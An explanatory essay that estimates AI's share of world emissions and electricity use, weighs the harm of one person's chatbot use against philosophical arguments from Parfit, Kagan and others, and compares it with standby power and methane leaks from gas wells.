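The physicist David MacKay made the same argument about phone chargers in *Sustainable Energy* (2008). A British Conservative Party policy paper had calculated that 25 million chargers left plugged in, at about one watt each, would use 0.219 TWh a year, enough for 66,000 homes. In the chapter *Every BIG helps*, MacKay accepts the sum but objects to the comparison. The chargers belong to about 25 million homes, and 66,000 is about a quarter of one percent of that. Chargers therefore use about a quarter of one percent of household electricity, whether we count one home or all of them. MacKay called this way of making small things sound big the "if-everyone" multiplying machine.

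The charger's share is much smaller when the total includes all energy. Elsewhere in the book, MacKay gives a typical charger's use as 0.01 kWh a day and the average European's use of all kinds of energy as 125 kWh a day, so the charger's share is 0.008%. In a day, the charger uses about as much energy as a car does in one second of driving. MacKay still advised people to switch chargers off, as long as they knew how little it achieved.

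MacKay allowed an exception for small contributions that all go to one person. If a million people each give £10 to the same accident victim, the victim receives £10 million, although the gifts are a tiny part of the donors' combined income. MacKay thought this exception did not apply to power, since everyone uses it, but data centres partly fit it because they handle millions of people's requests in one place. Masley, in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, compares them to a stadium, which strains a local grid more than a coffee shop does because it serves far more people at once. AI use can therefore be a tiny share of its users' electricity and still contribute to a large share of the demand in one Virginia county.

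### When the two shares are equal

An activity's share of world emissions is a weighted average of its shares of individual people's emissions, in which people who emit more count for more. As an equation, this is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where S is the activity's share of the world's emissions, each s is its share of one person's emissions, and each w is that person's share of the world's emissions. If every s is the same, S is the same too, which is Masley's case. If they differ, one person's share may be a poor guide to the world's.

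Suppose Ann emits 10,000 kg of carbon dioxide a year, 1 kg of it from AI, and Ben emits 2,000 kg, 20 kg of it from AI. AI's share is 0.01% for Ann and 1% for Ben. Together they emit 12,000 kg, of which 21 kg, or 0.175%, comes from AI. That is more than 17 times Ann's share, so Ann would be wrong to assume that AI's share of their combined emissions is as small as its share of her own. People who never fly would make the same mistake if they judged aviation's share of total emissions by their own.

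The personal figure must also cover every kind of use included in the total. Someone who counts their own chats, but not the AI that chooses posts for their feed or the AI their bank runs, is comparing only part of their share with the full total. AI meets neither condition, whereas phone chargers met both well because most homes had one and all of them did the same job.

### Testing the argument with Masley's numbers

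Masley estimates that AI caused around 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2024, about 15% of the emissions from all data centres. The world emitted 41,600 million tonnes, so AI's share was 0.07%. Masley also writes that 100 chatbot requests a day would add about 0.007% to a person's emissions. The first percentage is ten times the second, though Masley treats them as very similar.

Masley gives three reasons for the gap. The first is that people use many other AI applications without realising it, which is true and could explain a lot. The second is that Americans emit about 40 kg of carbon dioxide a day, compared with a world average of about 14 kg, so the same 100 requests would be almost three times as large a share of an average person's emissions. The third is that the average person in the world uses AI less than someone who sends 100 requests a day. But this makes the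 gap harder to explain, because AI's share of the world's emissions should then be lower than its share of that person's. The other applications would have to account for most of the gap and also make up for the people who hardly use chatbots.

The 0.007% is probably off by one decimal place. The same essay gives 28 g of carbon dioxide for 100 requests, including model training and hardware manufacture, which is 0.07% of 40 kg. Masley's other essay gives 0.0007% for a single request, which also makes 0.07% for 100. Against a broader figure of about 20 tonnes a year per American, which includes other greenhouse gases and imported goods, the share would be about 0.05%.

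After this correction, the personal share and the world share are almost the same, but only by coincidence. Few people send 100 requests a day. ChatGPT users average 26 messages a week, and most people in the world don't use it at all.

| Use of AI | Compared with | Share of emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 requests a day | One American's emissions | 0.05% to 0.07% |
| 26 requests a week | One American's emissions | 0.003% |
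| All ChatGPT requests | World emissions | 0.0008% |
| All AI in 2024 | World emissions | 0.07% |

The third row multiplies Drobnjak's estimate of 3.2 billion requests a day by 0.28 g each, which gives about 0.33 million tonnes a year. Ordinary chat is therefore a tiny share of a user's emissions and an even smaller share of the world's, as the share argument predicts. But the 0.33 million tonnes is only about 1% of the 30 million that Masley attributes to AI, so a person's chats are a poor basis for estimating AI's total share.

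### The same test with electricity

Electricity use is a cleaner test because it doesn't depend on how carbon-intensive the power is. According to Our World in Data, the European Union uses about 17 kWh of electricity per person per day, including factories and offices, and Americans use about twice as much. Ten typical requests at 0.3 Wh each use 3 Wh, or about 0.01% of an American's 34 kWh. AI-focused data centres use about 2% of the country's electricity, a share more than 200 times as large. For typical requests to account for that 2%, every American would have to send almost 2,300 a day.

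Part of this gap exists because American data centres also serve people in other countries. A worldwide calculation avoids that problem. The 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025 comes to about 53 Wh a day for each of the world's 8 billion people, enough for almost 180 typical requests. ChatGPT receives about 0.4 requests a day per person worldwide.

Most of AI's electricity goes to training, recommendations, business software and heavy tasks, so the share argument applies to ordinary chats but not to AI as a whole. It doesn't apply to every individual user either. Hausfather's coding agents used almost 9% of an American's share of electricity, and the 440 kg of carbon dioxide they would cause in a year is 3% of an average American's emissions. Masley estimates that going vegan, a change climate campaigners take seriously, prevents 400 kg a year, so agent use on this scale could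 cancel the benefit. An imaginary ChatGPT addict in Masley's essay, who sends 2,000 requests a day, would cause only half as much.

### AI's share of world emissions in 2025

Masley's estimate of 0.07% is for 2024, and the amount of AI computing has grown quickly since then. An estimate for 2025 goes as follows:

1. The IEA estimates that AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh, or 155 billion kWh.
2. Generating a kilowatt-hour for data centres released about 396 g of carbon dioxide in 2024, according to de Vries-Gao (2025), in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*. The figure comes from dividing the IEA's 182 million tonnes of emissions by the 460 TWh that power stations generated for data centres.
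3. Multiplying 155 billion kWh by 396 g gives 61 million tonnes.
4. The world emitted 42.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, including emissions from deforestation, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency. AI's share was therefore 0.14%.

This is slightly too low, because some electricity is lost between the power station and the data centre. Data centres consumed only about 415 of the 460 TWh, so each kilowatt-hour they used caused about 440 g. At that rate, AI-focused data centres caused 68 million tonnes, or 0.16% of the world's emissions. A fair estimate is about 0.15%, or roughly 8 kg a year per person worldwide, which is about as much as burning three and a half litres of petrol releases.

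The new share is twice Masley's partly because the two estimates use different methods, so AI's emissions didn't double in a year. Masley attributed 15% of data centres' electricity to AI, while AI-focused data centres, as the IEA defines them, used about a quarter of it in 2024. The method used here puts AI's share at about 0.11% for that year. The rest of the increase comes from the 50% growth in electricity use.

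De Vries-Gao estimates AI's emissions for 2025 at between 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes, or 0.08% to 0.19% of the world total. Both ends of the range are based on constant power demand throughout the year. The lower figure uses AI's demand at the end of 2024, and the higher uses the demand it might have reached by the end of 2025. The true figure is probably well inside that range, as are the figures of 61 and 68 million tonnes.

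It is harder to establish how clean the electricity was. De Vries-Gao found that large American technology companies reported emissions of 320 to 350 g per kWh, while the Chinese companies Tencent and Baidu reported about 570 g and 640 g. No company reported the emissions of its AI work separately. These estimates also leave out emissions from making the chips and constructing the buildings. Manufacturing accounts for 23% of the footprint of digital technology, but a smaller share of the footprint of data centres because they use so much electricity.

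AI therefore causes a small share of world emissions. The evidence for this is a direct estimate of AI's total emissions rather than the small footprint of a chat, which would be the same if the total were ten times as large.

### Small shares can grow

AI's share of energy use is rising, so a share that is small today may not stay small. *Oh I'm using more energy*, Doug Belshaw's reply to an early version of Masley's cheat sheet, objects that people are moving to reasoning models and that companies put AI into so many products that users are almost forced to use it. Belshaw, who co-wrote a report on AI for Friends of the Earth, expects electricity use to soar when everyone uses AI this way.

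If the number of users doubles and each uses AI as before, AI's share of world emissions rises but its share of each existing user's emissions doesn't. If people replace chats with agents, the personal share rises too, and anyone who relied on the old figure has to recalculate it. Belshaw's point about products that use AI by default is harder for Masley to answer, because people can't easily count requests they never chose to make.

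In 2025, the IEA's *AI and climate change* put all data centres at 0.5% of the emissions from burning fuel. The IEA expected that share to reach 1% by 2030 in its central case and 1.4% in its high-growth case. It expected emissions to rise over that period in only a few sectors, including data centres, road transport and aviation. Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context* notes that reports of emissions doubling or tripling sound dramatic partly because the baseline is low. If AI-focused data centres triple their electricity use by 2030, as the IEA expects, and their power gets no cleaner, their emissions will equal about 0.45% of today's world total. That share would still be small, but no longer negligible for a government trying to reach net zero.

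AI already accounts for a larger share of the growth in emissions than of total emissions. CSIRO reports that world emissions have risen by an average of 0.3% a year over the past decade, or about 130 million tonnes a year. By the calculation above, AI's emissions rose by a little over 20 million tonnes in 2025, about a sixth of that average. This comparison overstates AI's importance, because the 130 million tonnes is the net result of large increases in some places and large cuts in others. Increases from several other sources could each equal a sixth or more of it. Still, cuts elsewhere have to offset the increase from AI.

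### Every footprint can be divided into small shares

Any source of emissions looks negligible when divided finely enough. An American's 40 kg of emissions a day could be split into a thousand items of 40 g, each 0.1% of the total. Anyone who ignored every item that small would ignore the whole footprint. Governments can use the same reasoning to excuse their countries' emissions. According to CSIRO's figures, the countries outside China, the United States, India, the European Union and Japan together emit 38% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide. That is more than China's 32%, though each of them emits far less than China.

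One way to avoid this trap is to count everything that a single decision controls as one item. A kilometre of driving is a small item, but someone who replaces a petrol car changes a whole year of driving. In the earlier example, the car's petrol caused about 2,400 kg of carbon dioxide a year, or 16% of an average American's emissions. Someone who usually sends ChatGPT 26 requests a week and gives it up avoids less than 0.4 kg a year. A year of ordinary chat is still a small item, but a year of driving or heavy agent use is not.

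Companies' decisions control far more requests. Putting a simple AI answer above every web search in the world would use 4 TWh of electricity a year, by the IEA's figure. That would emit up to 1.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, as much as the petrol for about 730,000 such cars, even though each answer would be a negligible share of the recipient's emissions.

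## Whether one person's use makes a difference

Ordinary chat accounts for a tiny share of a person's emissions, but it could still do some harm. How much depends on what would change if the person sent fewer requests. Published averages don't measure this because they divide all the electricity a service uses among its requests, including electricity it would have used anyway. The *extra energy* of a request is how much more energy the service uses than it would have used without that request.

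### In the data centre

When a message arrives, the server that answers it is usually already working on a batch of other requests, and they share the work of reading the model from memory. *JouleShare* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much energy this saves with small open models. Groups of eight requests used an average of 0.55 Wh when the chip served them together and 2.4 Wh when it served them one at a time.

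In a follow-up, *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the energy each request adds from the energy the whole batch shares. They measured energy in joules (3,600 joules make one watt-hour).

| Requests in the batch | Energy one request adds | Its part of the shared energy | Added energy as a share of its total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17–21 joules | 71 joules | About a fifth |
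| 256 | 17–21 joules | 5 joules | Over three-quarters |

If one of the 16 users had not sent a request, the chip would still have read the model for the other 15, so it would have saved only about a fifth of the average energy per request. Large services have a strong incentive to run big batches, so the energy each request adds is probably closer to the average, but they don't publish batch sizes. Part of the added energy is idle power, which the chip would keep drawing after it finished the remaining work.

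Some overheads, such as the energy used by spare machines, stay the same when someone sends one fewer request. Garland and Heneghan's 31% allowance for overheads combines 8% for uneven demand over the day, 10% for networking and 10% for spare machines. A request that uses 0.3 Wh on average with these overheads uses 0.23 Wh without them. If the request itself adds three-quarters of that 0.23 Wh, not sending it saves about 0.17 Wh.

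Companies order chips and buildings months or years ahead, which also gives them time to adjust overheads such as spare machines and cooling. If millions of people used chatbots less for a year, a company would need fewer servers and less overhead, and the energy saved per request would approach the average energy used per request. But while chips are scarce, other work takes up the freed capacity, so sending fewer requests saves no energy. A lasting fall in demand might also discourage companies from training new models, though nobody has estimated by how much.

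### At the power station

Power stations have to match demand at every moment, so when demand falls, some of them burn less fuel. Nuclear, wind and solar plants usually keep running, because once they are built, producing more electricity costs little. Gas and coal plants adjust their output instead, so the extra electricity generated for a data centre is often dirtier than the grid's average.

Shi and Yan (2026), in *One number per hour is not enough*, simulated the effect of extra demand on PJM, the American grid region that includes most of Virginia, using 682 fossil-fuel generating units and every hour of 2025. An extra 100 megawatts of demand caused 0.65 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh in January and 0.69 kg in July, compared with averages of 0.35 and 0.36 kg for all the region's electricity. The simulation probably overstates the difference because it ignores the limits of power lines.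 A coal plant responded to demand in 45% to 49% of the simulated hours in those two months, but in PJM's data for a site in northern Virginia, coal did so only 21% to 28% of the time.

By these figures, multiplying a request's average energy use of 0.3 Wh by the grid's average emissions rate gives about 0.11 g of carbon dioxide. Multiplying the 0.17 Wh of extra energy by the higher emissions rate of the plants that respond to the added demand also gives about 0.11 g. The lower energy figure and the higher emissions rate happen to cancel out here, but they would not with a smaller batch or a cleaner grid.

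Giving up chatbots for good differs in effect from skipping one request, because lasting changes in demand influence which power plants companies build. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) calls this effect the *build margin*, and calls changes in how much existing plants run the *operating margin*. New demand can lead companies to build wind and solar farms as well as gas plants.

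Gagnon and Cole (2022), in *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid*, compared three ways of predicting how added demand changes emissions. They added 31 patterns of demand to a model of the American grid, simulated 20 years, and checked each prediction against the emissions in the model.

| Emission rate | What it measures | Typical error (kg per MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Total emissions divided by total electricity use | 201 |
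| Short-run marginal | Response of the plants that already exist | 476 |
| Long-run marginal | Response of existing plants and of construction | 131 |

The short-run rate was too high for all 31 patterns because it left out the wind and solar farms that the new demand led to. The average was more accurate, but mostly because two of its errors offset each other. The long-run rate had an advantage in this test because it came from the same model that supplied the correct answers. Most of the patterns caused between 0.2 and 0.5 kg per kWh.

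Those projections predate the rush to build gas plants for data centres. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) cites an IEA scenario in which renewables provide about 45% of the additional supply for data centres to 2035, while gas generation for them grows by 220 to 285 TWh. For a habit that lasts for years, the 0.4 kg per kWh used for the electric car is a reasonable middle value, but the true figure could be half that or much higher.

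### Whether one person's emissions do harm

Some philosophers think that emissions on this scale don't harm anyone. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, considers someone who drives a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday just for fun. He goes through a series of moral principles and concludes that none shows that individuals are obliged to reduce their emissions.

His argument depends partly on what it means to cause something. The Blog of the APA article *Climate change and individual responsibility* (2016) illustrates this with a flood that injures someone 35 years from now. The flood would have happened without one driver's emissions, so they weren't necessary for it. They also weren't sufficient, because no single car can cause a flood. The same is true of almost anyone's emissions, including a chatbot user's.

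Sinnott-Armstrong denies only that the Sunday drive breaks a moral obligation. *It's Not My Fault* allows that not wasting petrol is morally better, and that it may be right to publicly condemn wasteful driving. He thinks people should put their effort into changing laws.

A test that clears everyone is hard to accept when everyone together does serious harm. Parfit (1984) discusses this problem in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics," a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. In one of his cases, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform, but five people stand on it. Together they save the miners, although any one of the five could have stayed off without changing the outcome.

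Another mistake on Parfit's list is to assume that an effect too small to notice can't make an act right or wrong. He imagines a thousand wounded, thirsty men in a desert and a thousand people who each have a pint of water. These people can pour their water into a cart, to be divided equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice. If unnoticeable benefits didn't count, nobody would have a reason to pour, and the men would stay thirsty.

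The New Statesman retells Parfit's better-known version, which involves harm instead of benefit. A thousand torturers have a thousand victims. In the ordinary case, each torturer increases one victim's pain in a thousand small steps. In the variation, each presses a button that increases every victim's pain by one step. No victim can feel the difference one torturer makes, so each torturer could claim to be harmless, but by the end of the day the victims are in as much agony as in the ordinary case.

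Masley writes that a person's emissions will "literally never matter for the climate", because nobody in a hundred years will notice a difference in the weather. The torturers could defend themselves the same way, which is a problem for this claim. But Masley doesn't need it, since his argument about shares works just as well if every gram of emissions does a little harm. The example also doesn't settle much about chatbots, because pressing the torturers' button has no purpose except to cause pain, whereas a request may do its sender far more good than it does others harm.

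Parfit at first concluded that people must sometimes judge an act by what a whole group does together. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew this and wrote that "the mistake was mine". He then held that the effects of each person's own act are enough to explain what is wrong with it, if we count tiny or unlikely effects. Anyone who accepts this has to estimate the harm from one person's AI use and can't simply point to the total.

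### Small chances of large effects

Sometimes one more act makes no difference unless it crosses a threshold. Kagan (2011), in an essay that grew out of Parfit's chapter, uses the example of buying a chicken. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he sells 25. Most customers have no effect on how many he orders, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, so the expected effect (the size of the effect multiplied by its probability) is one chicken per customer.

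The same calculation works for servers. Suppose a company adds a server for every million requests it receives a day, and each server uses 300 kWh a day. Someone who starts to send one more request a day has a one-in-a-million chance of making the company buy a server:

300 kWh × 1/1,000,000 = 0.3 Wh

Although one user will almost certainly have no effect, the expected effect equals the average energy of a request. According to Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, this holds only if the buyer doesn't know how close the next threshold is, and buyers hardly ever know.

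Parfit argues that even a one-in-a-million chance can be worth considering. If an engineer ignored a one-in-a-million daily risk in each part of a nuclear reactor, there would soon be a catastrophe, because there are many parts and many reactors. Parfit also considers an American voter in a large, closely contested state, who might have a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. The United States then had roughly 200 million people, so voting would be worthwhile if the better candidate benefited the average citizen by more than half the burden of voting.

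Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that the expected effect can be far below the average because supply chains have slack. A shop that routinely orders more than it sells and throws the rest away may not change its order for years, whatever one customer does. If the company in the server example follows an ordering plan that responds to actual demand only one time in ten, the expected effect of a daily request falls from 0.3 to 0.03 Wh. While the company can't get more chips at any price, the effect is zero.

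But slack can't reduce the effect for everyone all the time. If a million fewer daily requests would eventually lead the company to run one server fewer, then dropping one of those requests, or several together, must trigger that decision. A user who doesn't know where the threshold is should expect that making one fewer request a day will save about a millionth of a server. Budolfson's point is stronger for people who have good reason to think they are far from a threshold, as chatbot users may be during a chip shortage. A user's effect can also be larger than this average, because a company that takes new users as a sign of faster growth may build more than those users need.

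Julia Nefsky, another critic of Kagan, doubts that thresholds always exist. Taking grains from a heap of sand one by one eventually leaves no heap, but no single grain seems to make the difference. In the same way, many small acts might together turn mild suffering into severe suffering even though no single act makes it worse. If so, there may be no threshold that one person's act has a small chance of crossing.

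Nefsky's objection is more convincing for pain than for climate change. Heat can cause discomfort with no clear boundary, but a person either dies in a heatwave or survives it, and a river either overflows a wall or doesn't. Chellappah adds in *Collective Action & Climate Change* that weather is chaotic, so a small emission could cause a drought many years later or just as easily prevent one. Chellappah argues that these random effects cancel out on average, leaving the harm from a slightly warmer climate. Economists try to estimate this harm for each tonne of carbon dioxide.

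### The harm from a year of use

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $190 of damage worldwide. With Masley's figure of 28 g for 100 requests, the estimate for a heavy user of ordinary chat goes as follows:

1. Sending 100 requests a day causes 28 g × 365 = 10.2 kg of carbon dioxide a year.
2. At $190 a tonne, each kilogram does 19 cents of damage.
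3. A year of use therefore does about $2 of damage.

The agency also gave figures of $120 and $340, depending on how much less one values harm in the distant future than harm today. With those figures, the damage would be between $1.20 and $3.50 a year. The $2 may be more than the damage the person would prevent by stopping, because the 28 g includes a share of the emissions from training that has already happened.

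| Use | Carbon dioxide | Damage at $190 a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 26 requests a week for a year | 0.4 kg | 7 cents |
| 100 requests a day for a year | 10 kg | $2 |
| Coding agents on 230 working days | 200 kg | $38 |
| Coding agents as heavily as Hausfather used them, for a year | 440 kg | $84 |
| One seat on a flight across the United States | About 250 kg | About $48 |

The third row uses Bahi's central estimate of 2,150 Wh for a developer's day. Both agent rows count only electricity, at 0.4 kg per kWh, and would be somewhat higher if they included training and hardware, as the first two rows do. The flight comes from Kellogg Insight's *Should I Feel Guilty about Using AI?* (2025), an interview with Matthew Roling, a climate specialist at Northwestern University's business school. One such flight does as much damage as 24 years of sending 100 requests a day, but less damage than a year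 of agent use on Hausfather's scale.

Kellogg Insight also gives 5 g of carbon dioxide for a standard AI query, 18 times Masley's figure. At that rate, 100 requests a day would do $35 of damage a year. But this estimate is almost certainly too high for ordinary chat, because on an average grid 5 g corresponds to about 12 Wh of electricity, about 40 times the published figures for a typical request.

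A single request does about five thousandths of a cent of damage. If someone's time is worth $20 an hour, the request makes up for that by saving a hundredth of a second. Hausfather's agents do 23 cents of damage a day, which they would make up for by saving about 40 seconds a day. The benefit of a useful request easily exceeds the damage, but a useless request doesn't justify even this small amount.

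Tiny amounts of damage still add up. At $190 a tonne, AI's 2025 emissions of 61 to 68 million tonnes did about $12 billion of damage. A government therefore has good reason to spend money on reducing those emissions, though a chatbot user has little reason to spend even a minute on reducing their own $2 of damage.

Other estimates express the harm in human lives. John Broome, a philosopher and economist, calculated very roughly that the lifetime emissions of someone in a rich country, about 800 tonnes, destroy half a year of healthy life. At that rate, the 10 kg emitted by a year of 100 requests a day destroys a little over three minutes. The philosopher John Nolt put the harm much higher, estimating that an average American's emissions cause serious suffering or death for two people in the future. That is about 0.43 hours of serious harm per kilogram, so a 25-mile drive in an inefficient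 car would cause someone an afternoon of serious harm, and a year of 100 requests a day would cause more than four hours of it.

The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 80, partly because Nolt counts harm over the next thousand years. Broome's is consistent with the damage in dollars, since $190 a tonne works out to about $35 for each hour of healthy life lost. With Nolt's estimate, $190 a tonne would value an hour of serious suffering at 44 cents, which is far too low. If Nolt is right, $2 greatly understates the harm from a year of chat. But the dollar figures for driving and flying would be too low by the same factor, so chat would still be a poor place to start cutting.

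None of these figures includes the air pollution from gas turbines near a data centre, or higher electricity bills for its neighbours.

### Fairness, complicity and acting together

Some moral questions depend on more than the amount of damage. Broome thinks that harming other people for one's own benefit is unjust even if the harm is small, and that people should therefore cancel out their emissions by paying for equal cuts elsewhere. For a year of chat, that means a cut of about 10 kg. People might also owe a fair contribution to a joint effort, just as evading $2 of tax is wrong even though public services won't suffer. But this duty applies to a person's total emissions, so someone who has done their part by giving up a flight has no further duty to give up chatbots.

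Even a person whose use makes no difference may be complicit. Chellappah argues that airline passengers share responsibility for a flight's emissions even if the plane would have left without them, because they took part. A chatbot user takes part in what a data centre does in much the same way. It is harder to say how much responsibility each participant bears. Parfit rejects dividing the total equally because it can lead people to do less good. In his example, a rescuer can either join three others to save a hundred people or go elsewhere and save ten whom nobody else would reach. Counted in equal shares, the rescuer would save 25 people by joining the group, but someone else is ready to take that place, so going elsewhere would save ten more people in total.

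Users could also have a duty to act together. Parfit's original principle for such cases applies only when people believe that enough others will join in. Masley similarly thinks that addressing climate change requires simple rules that cut emissions a lot and that people can see others following. A rule against casual chatbot use would be simple, but it would cut emissions very little, and users can't see one another's requests.

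Personal restraint might still help bring about larger changes. In *Individualism, Structuralism, and Climate Change*, Brownstein, Kelly and Madva (2021) reject the choice between changing habits and changing institutions, because each depends on the other. Laws need public support, for example, and they make some habits easier. They regard it as an open empirical question when green consumption leads people into activism and when it replaces it. A business that buys AI has more direct influence. Roling recalls a video-game producer that considered the carbon emissions of server farms when choosing a cloud provider.

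The same doubt applies to political action, since one member seldom decides whether a campaign succeeds. Masley imagines that Kate joins 499 others in a successful year-long effort to keep a nuclear plant open for ten more years, and he credits her with preventing 70,000 tonnes of emissions. That is an equal share of 35 million tonnes, the kind of calculation Parfit warned against. Kate's expected effect depends on how much her joining raised the chance of success. If she raised it by only one in a million, the expected saving would be 35 tonnes, which equals the emissions from sending 100 requests a day for more than 3,000 years.

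## How other small sources added up

Small sources added up to large totals long before chatbots. Examples are appliances that draw electricity while switched off, leaking gas wells, car exhausts and fertilised fields. Governments and companies have tried to reduce the waste or pollution from all four, with very different results.

### The tyranny of small decisions

The American economist Alfred Kahn described the general problem in a 1966 essay, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". Kahn lived in Ithaca, New York, where most travellers preferred to drive or fly, so the railway sold too few tickets and ended its passenger service. But the train had been the only reliable way in and out of town in bad weather, and Kahn would have paid something to keep it available.

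Suppose 30,000 residents each think it worth $20 a year to have a train to fall back on, and the service loses $400,000 a year. The residents would gain by covering the loss together, because the train is worth $600,000 a year to them. But the railway earns money only from tickets. Each traveller decides only how to make one journey, and thousands of these decisions together determine whether the town has a railway, though nobody considers that question directly.

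The ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to nature in 1982, in "Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions". Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshes between 1950 and 1970 as landowners converted hundreds of small tracts one by one. Nobody planned the overall loss, and no authority ever had to decide whether to allow it. Odum thought the Florida Everglades had declined in the same way, one canal, road or housing estate at a time.

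Kahn and Odum wanted someone to make the large decision deliberately, and neither essay is mainly an appeal for personal restraint. If one Ithaca resident had taken the train out of duty, the railway would have sold one more ticket and probably closed anyway. Such a decision is much easier to make for some kinds of small source than for others.

### Standby power

Part of a television must stay on to detect the signal from its remote control. In the 1990s Alan Meier, a scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, noticed how many household appliances were never fully off. Energy specialists called this "leaking electricity" because the devices used energy without doing the job people bought them for, according to a news release from the laboratory (Chen, 1997). The usual name now is *standby power*.

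Most appliances drew between 1 and 20 watts on standby. *You Won't Find These Leaks with a Blower Door* (Rainer, Greenberg and Meier) put total standby power at 50 to 100 watts in a typical home and about 5 gigawatts across the United States. Over a year, 5 gigawatts comes to about 44 TWh, the output of five or six large power stations. Standby power accounted for 5% to 10% of household electricity in the United States and over 10% in Japan.

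Ross and Meier (2000), in *Whole-House Measurements of Standby Power Consumption*, measured standby power in ten California homes and found that it ranged from 14 to 169 watts, averaging 67. It accounted for 5% to 26% of each home's electricity use. Televisions, set-top boxes and printers used the most. Standby power also varied widely between appliances that did the same job, so some evidently used more than they needed.

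Households had little reason to reduce standby power. A device that draws 5 watts all year uses 44 kWh, which costs about $7 at 15 cents per kWh. Few people would unplug the television every night to save part of that, and shoppers couldn't see how much power a model used on standby.

Manufacturers could fix the problem far more easily. Many appliances had an old type of power supply that wasted electricity whenever it was plugged in. A newer type, the switch-mode power supply, cut standby losses by 60% to 80%. In *Reducing Leaking Electricity to 1 Watt*, Meier, Huber and Rosen examined the components that appliances need on standby and concluded that nearly every appliance could run them on a total of one watt or less, at little or no extra cost. They proposed one watt as a limit for every appliance.

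Governments gradually turned this proposal into law. California's limits, which took effect in January 2006, were the world's first mandatory ones, according to Berkeley Lab's *Pulling the plug on standby power*. The European Union set a limit of one watt for many household devices in 2010 and halved it in 2013. Rules in one large market can also improve products sold elsewhere. Meier gives the example of a computer designed in the United States, assembled in China from Japanese and Korean parts, and sold in Europe. A manufacturer with customers in several countries may find it simplest to build one version that meets the strictest rule.

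Each device now uses much less energy, but the total has fallen far less. *Low Power Mode Energy Use in California Homes* (Meier and Nordman, 2012) reported on a 2008 study that found an average of 44 products per home drawing power while off, asleep or otherwise not in full use. Together they drew 112 watts, or 980 kWh a year, about 13% of household electricity. The paper notes that these modes, if counted as a single use, were the fourth-largest use of electricity in the home.

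The 112 watts includes more than standby, so it isn't directly comparable with the 67 watts in the earlier study of ten homes. The products' lowest-power modes accounted for about 54 watts, or 1.2 watts per product. The average product was already close to the one-watt target, yet together the 44 products drew nearly as much as the 67 watts in the earlier study. If each had drawn 5 watts, the total would have been 220 watts. Many of these products were older than California's limits, so the limits can't explain all of the improvement.

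In 2017, Meier and Siderius reported in *Should the next standby power target be 0-watt?* that efforts to reduce each device's standby use had achieved considerable success. But a huge increase in the number of products had offset the savings, and many now needed extra power to stay connected to a network. The standby limits applied to each device, and no rule limited how many a household could own.

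### Methane leaks from oil and gas

Methane, the main component of natural gas, warms the climate more than 80 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over 20 years. By official estimates, the oil and gas industry causes nearly a third of the methane that human activity releases in the United States. The gas escapes through worn valves and loose fittings, from storage tanks, and from flares that should burn it but have gone out. Some equipment also vents gas by design.

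A few leaks release most of the methane that escapes from natural gas systems. *Methane Leaks from Natural Gas Systems Follow Extreme Distributions* (Brandt, Heath and Cooley, 2016) analysed about 15,000 measurements from 18 sources. Leak sizes were more unequal than American incomes. Within a given category of equipment, the largest 5% of leaks typically released more than half of the methane, which the paper calls the "5–50 rule". Only 0.5% to 2% of components leak measurably at all, so the *super-emitters* responsible for that largest 5% are fewer than one in a thousand components.

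Super-emitters are often sites where something has broken. *Super-emitters in natural gas infrastructure are caused by abnormal process conditions* gives examples such as a valve that sticks open and sends gas into a tank that vents to the air. In a 2024 study led by Evan Sherwin and based on about a million aerial measurements, fewer than 2% of well sites released at least half of the methane from well sites. Repairing a small number of faults could therefore save a lot of gas. Sherwin said in the Los Angeles Times' *US energy industry methane emissions are triple what government thinks, study finds* (2024) that bringing roughly 1% of sites under control would mean "we're halfway there".

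Other research has drawn attention to the small sites. Omara, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2022), in *Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites*, studied sites that produce no more than 15 barrels of oil a day, or the equivalent in gas. There were 565,000 of them in 2019, about 80% of all American well sites, but they produced only 6% of the country's oil and gas. Their methane emissions add up as follows:

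0.8 kg an hour × 8,760 hours × 565,000 sites = about 4 million tonnes a year

That is roughly half of the methane from all American well sites, with an estimated range of 37% to 75%. These wells lose more than 10% of the methane they produce, compared with 1.5% for well sites in general. Many are old and neglected. Field teams have found rusted equipment, wellheads covered in weeds, and leaks they could hear or smell.

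A broader study, *Small emission sources in aggregate disproportionately account for a large majority of...* (Williams, Omara and colleagues, 2025), added compressor stations, processing plants and flares, for a total of about 674,000 facilities. Those emitting less than 100 kg an hour, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) threshold for a super-emitter, released 70% of the methane.

The two sets of findings seem to contradict each other, mostly because of different definitions of a small source. Suppose 95 wells each leak 0.4 kg an hour and another five each leak 8 kg.

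- The 95 wells release 38 kg an hour and the five release 40 kg, so 5% of the wells account for just over half of the total.
- All 100 wells are far below 100 kg an hour, so by the EPA's threshold small sources account for the whole total.

The five leakiest wells are super-emitters compared with their neighbours but small sources compared with a failed flare at a large plant. Omara and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real data. Low-production sites emit about half of all well-site methane, and the worst 5% of those sites emit about half of that share.

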